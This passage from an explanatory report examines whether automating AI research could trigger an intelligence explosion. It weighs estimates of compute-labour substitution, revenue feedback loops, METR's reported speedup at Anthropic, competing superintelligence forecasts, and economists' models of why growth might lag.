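If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below one, adding labour without more compute eventually achieves almost nothing. An explosion would then require progress to speed up even with a constant human workforce, which the paper describes as fairly implausible.

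Cotra's estimate of the uplift at Anthropic and Redwood Research's rule both use an elasticity of exactly one. With that elasticity and the exponents of 1.40 and 1.01 from the full-automation model, labour's share would have to exceed 0.72 for full automation to lead to an explosion on fixed hardware. Cotra uses 0.5, and Redwood Research's range goes up to 0.7, so there would be no explosion under either set of assumptions. Full automation could still bring a large temporary speedup. By Redwood Research's rule, a 30-fold increase in research labour would at first make algorithmic progress about 6.5 times as fast.

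The paper estimates the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by buying much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, well above one. But when the paper counts experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

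The first estimate allows for an explosion, the second practically rules it out, and the data are too poor to show which is right. For lack of better figures, the paper assumes that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the paper says its second estimate "could be badly wrong". Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests a very different ratio, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of compute spending.

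METR's finding provides some newer evidence, and Davidson argues that it counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Anthropic's pace doubled even though its training compute was not growing any faster. But the finding doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. It also can't show what would happen if training compute stopped growing, since some of the recent algorithmic gains may work only at larger scales.

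### Feedback through money and chips

A company with better models also earns more, which it can spend on chips for training and experiments. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and two co-authors, 2026) develops a general theory of such feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues apply the theory to AI and find that the strengths of the loops add up, so progress can accelerate even if no single loop is strong enough to cause this alone.

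As a rough calculation, take the weaker estimate from before, in which the research loop has a strength of 0.28 and labour is half of research effort. Suppose that a company whose income doubles adds chips twice as fast. The combined strength of the loops would then reach one if each ECI point raised the company's income by about 7 percent. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the index has risen 14 points a year, or about 8 percent per point.

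Taken literally, this would put the industry just past the threshold, but it overstates the effect of capability on revenue, which also grew because companies bought more chips to serve customers and raised money from investors. These loops are also slower than software research because chip factories and power plants take years to build. Growth accounting would attribute much of this kind of acceleration to inputs, so an analyst who looked only for a growing residual would miss it.

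### Forecasts after METR's assessment

In November 2026, Cotra argued that a "naive extrapolation" of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. If AI already makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as fast, the better models they build should speed them up further, and the acceleration would compound. The argument depends on METR being right about the speedup and its cause, and on each further advance speeding up research by a similar proportion.

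The last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was exactly twice the old one. These invented cases show how much progress would follow in the next 12 months, in years of progress at the old pace:

| What happens to the pace | Progress in the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 2 years |
| It doubles again over the 12 months | 2.9 years |
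| It doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 3.4 years, becoming infinite after 17 months |
| It doubles with every year's worth of progress | Infinite after 9 months |

The third case resembles the past year, when the pace doubled while Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress. But one doubling is far too little evidence to choose among these cases. Only the last case produces an explosion within a year. In the others, whether superintelligence arrives by then depends on how far away it is at the start.

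The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this milestone roughly as when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before METR's report, even the most bullish of them gave a 50 percent chance of reaching it before 2029.

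Tadepalli (2026) thinks such changes are too large in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR did not rule out faster growth of experimental compute as an important cause of Anthropic's speedup. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. By Redwood Research's rule, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

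Tadepalli also tests the reported uplifts by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If Anthropic's uplift were sevenfold, the company should rather lose 91 percent of its experimental compute than its frontier models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2, an older model, and the median answer was 30 percent. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The uplift over having no AI should be higher, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but the survey result is still hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain unless Anthropic's staff benefit much more than OpenAI's.

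Forecasters outside this exchange disagree too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, estimated the chance of a threefold speedup in the growth of effective compute. They also cite a prediction by Jack Clark of Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a conversation between Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated the returns to research in chess and other software, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, their main disagreement was over the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029:

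| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| Experts | August 2025 | The same | 20% |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 | 35–65% |
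| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion, with AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same | Over 50% |

The probabilities are for different events, so they are not directly comparable. The 2025 forecasts now look somewhat low, since METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 3 at Anthropic more than two years before the deadline. But METR studied only one company, and measured its benchmark scores rather than its effective compute.

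### Why the economy could lag behind

Economists who model the whole economy tend to expect a slower acceleration. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) began with a growth account of American business. They found that total factor productivity would have grown 87 percent less from 1950 to 2023 if no further tasks had been automated. They used ChatGPT to measure how many tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic".

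In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks are "weak links", so the tasks that people still do limit total output however good machines become at the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti calculated that infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 50 percent.

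In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In another, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

These results do not directly contradict Cotra's forecast. AI research could accelerate long before AI automates most other work, and both simulations rely on past rates of automation. If a superhuman AI researcher did arrive in 2027, even the rates from the computer industry might be far too low. The model is more useful for showing which data to watch than as a forecast.

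National statistics would give little advance notice of an explosion in growth. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always do 3 percent of them. The first ends in explosive growth and the second in growth of 0.5 percent a year, yet the two are indistinguishable for 75 years. In a third simulation, growth exploded while capital's share of income stayed roughly constant, so watching for a rising capital share would not help either. The later version projects an increase in growth of about half a percentage point for 2075. American productivity growth has risen by more than that since 2022, and economists cannot tell how much of the rise is due to AI.

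### Could better company data settle the dispute?

Data from inside AI companies would reveal a change in pace much sooner. If Anthropic's pace doubled again, from 29 to 58 points a year, and its scores were as scattered as those in the invented index used earlier, the change would be visible in four or five months. Data on inference spending and experimental compute would also help determine how much of the speedup comes from AI.

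Other disagreements could remain even if the current pace were measured perfectly. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while many sceptics accept that automation but expect progress to stall on other work, where data are harder to collect. Similarly, a compute bottleneck that takes hold only at eight times the old pace would not show up in data from a company moving at twice the old pace. Evidence of it would appear only once the pace had reached that level, and in the third case in the table of invented paths, the pace would then rise from 8 to 16 times the old one in about two months.
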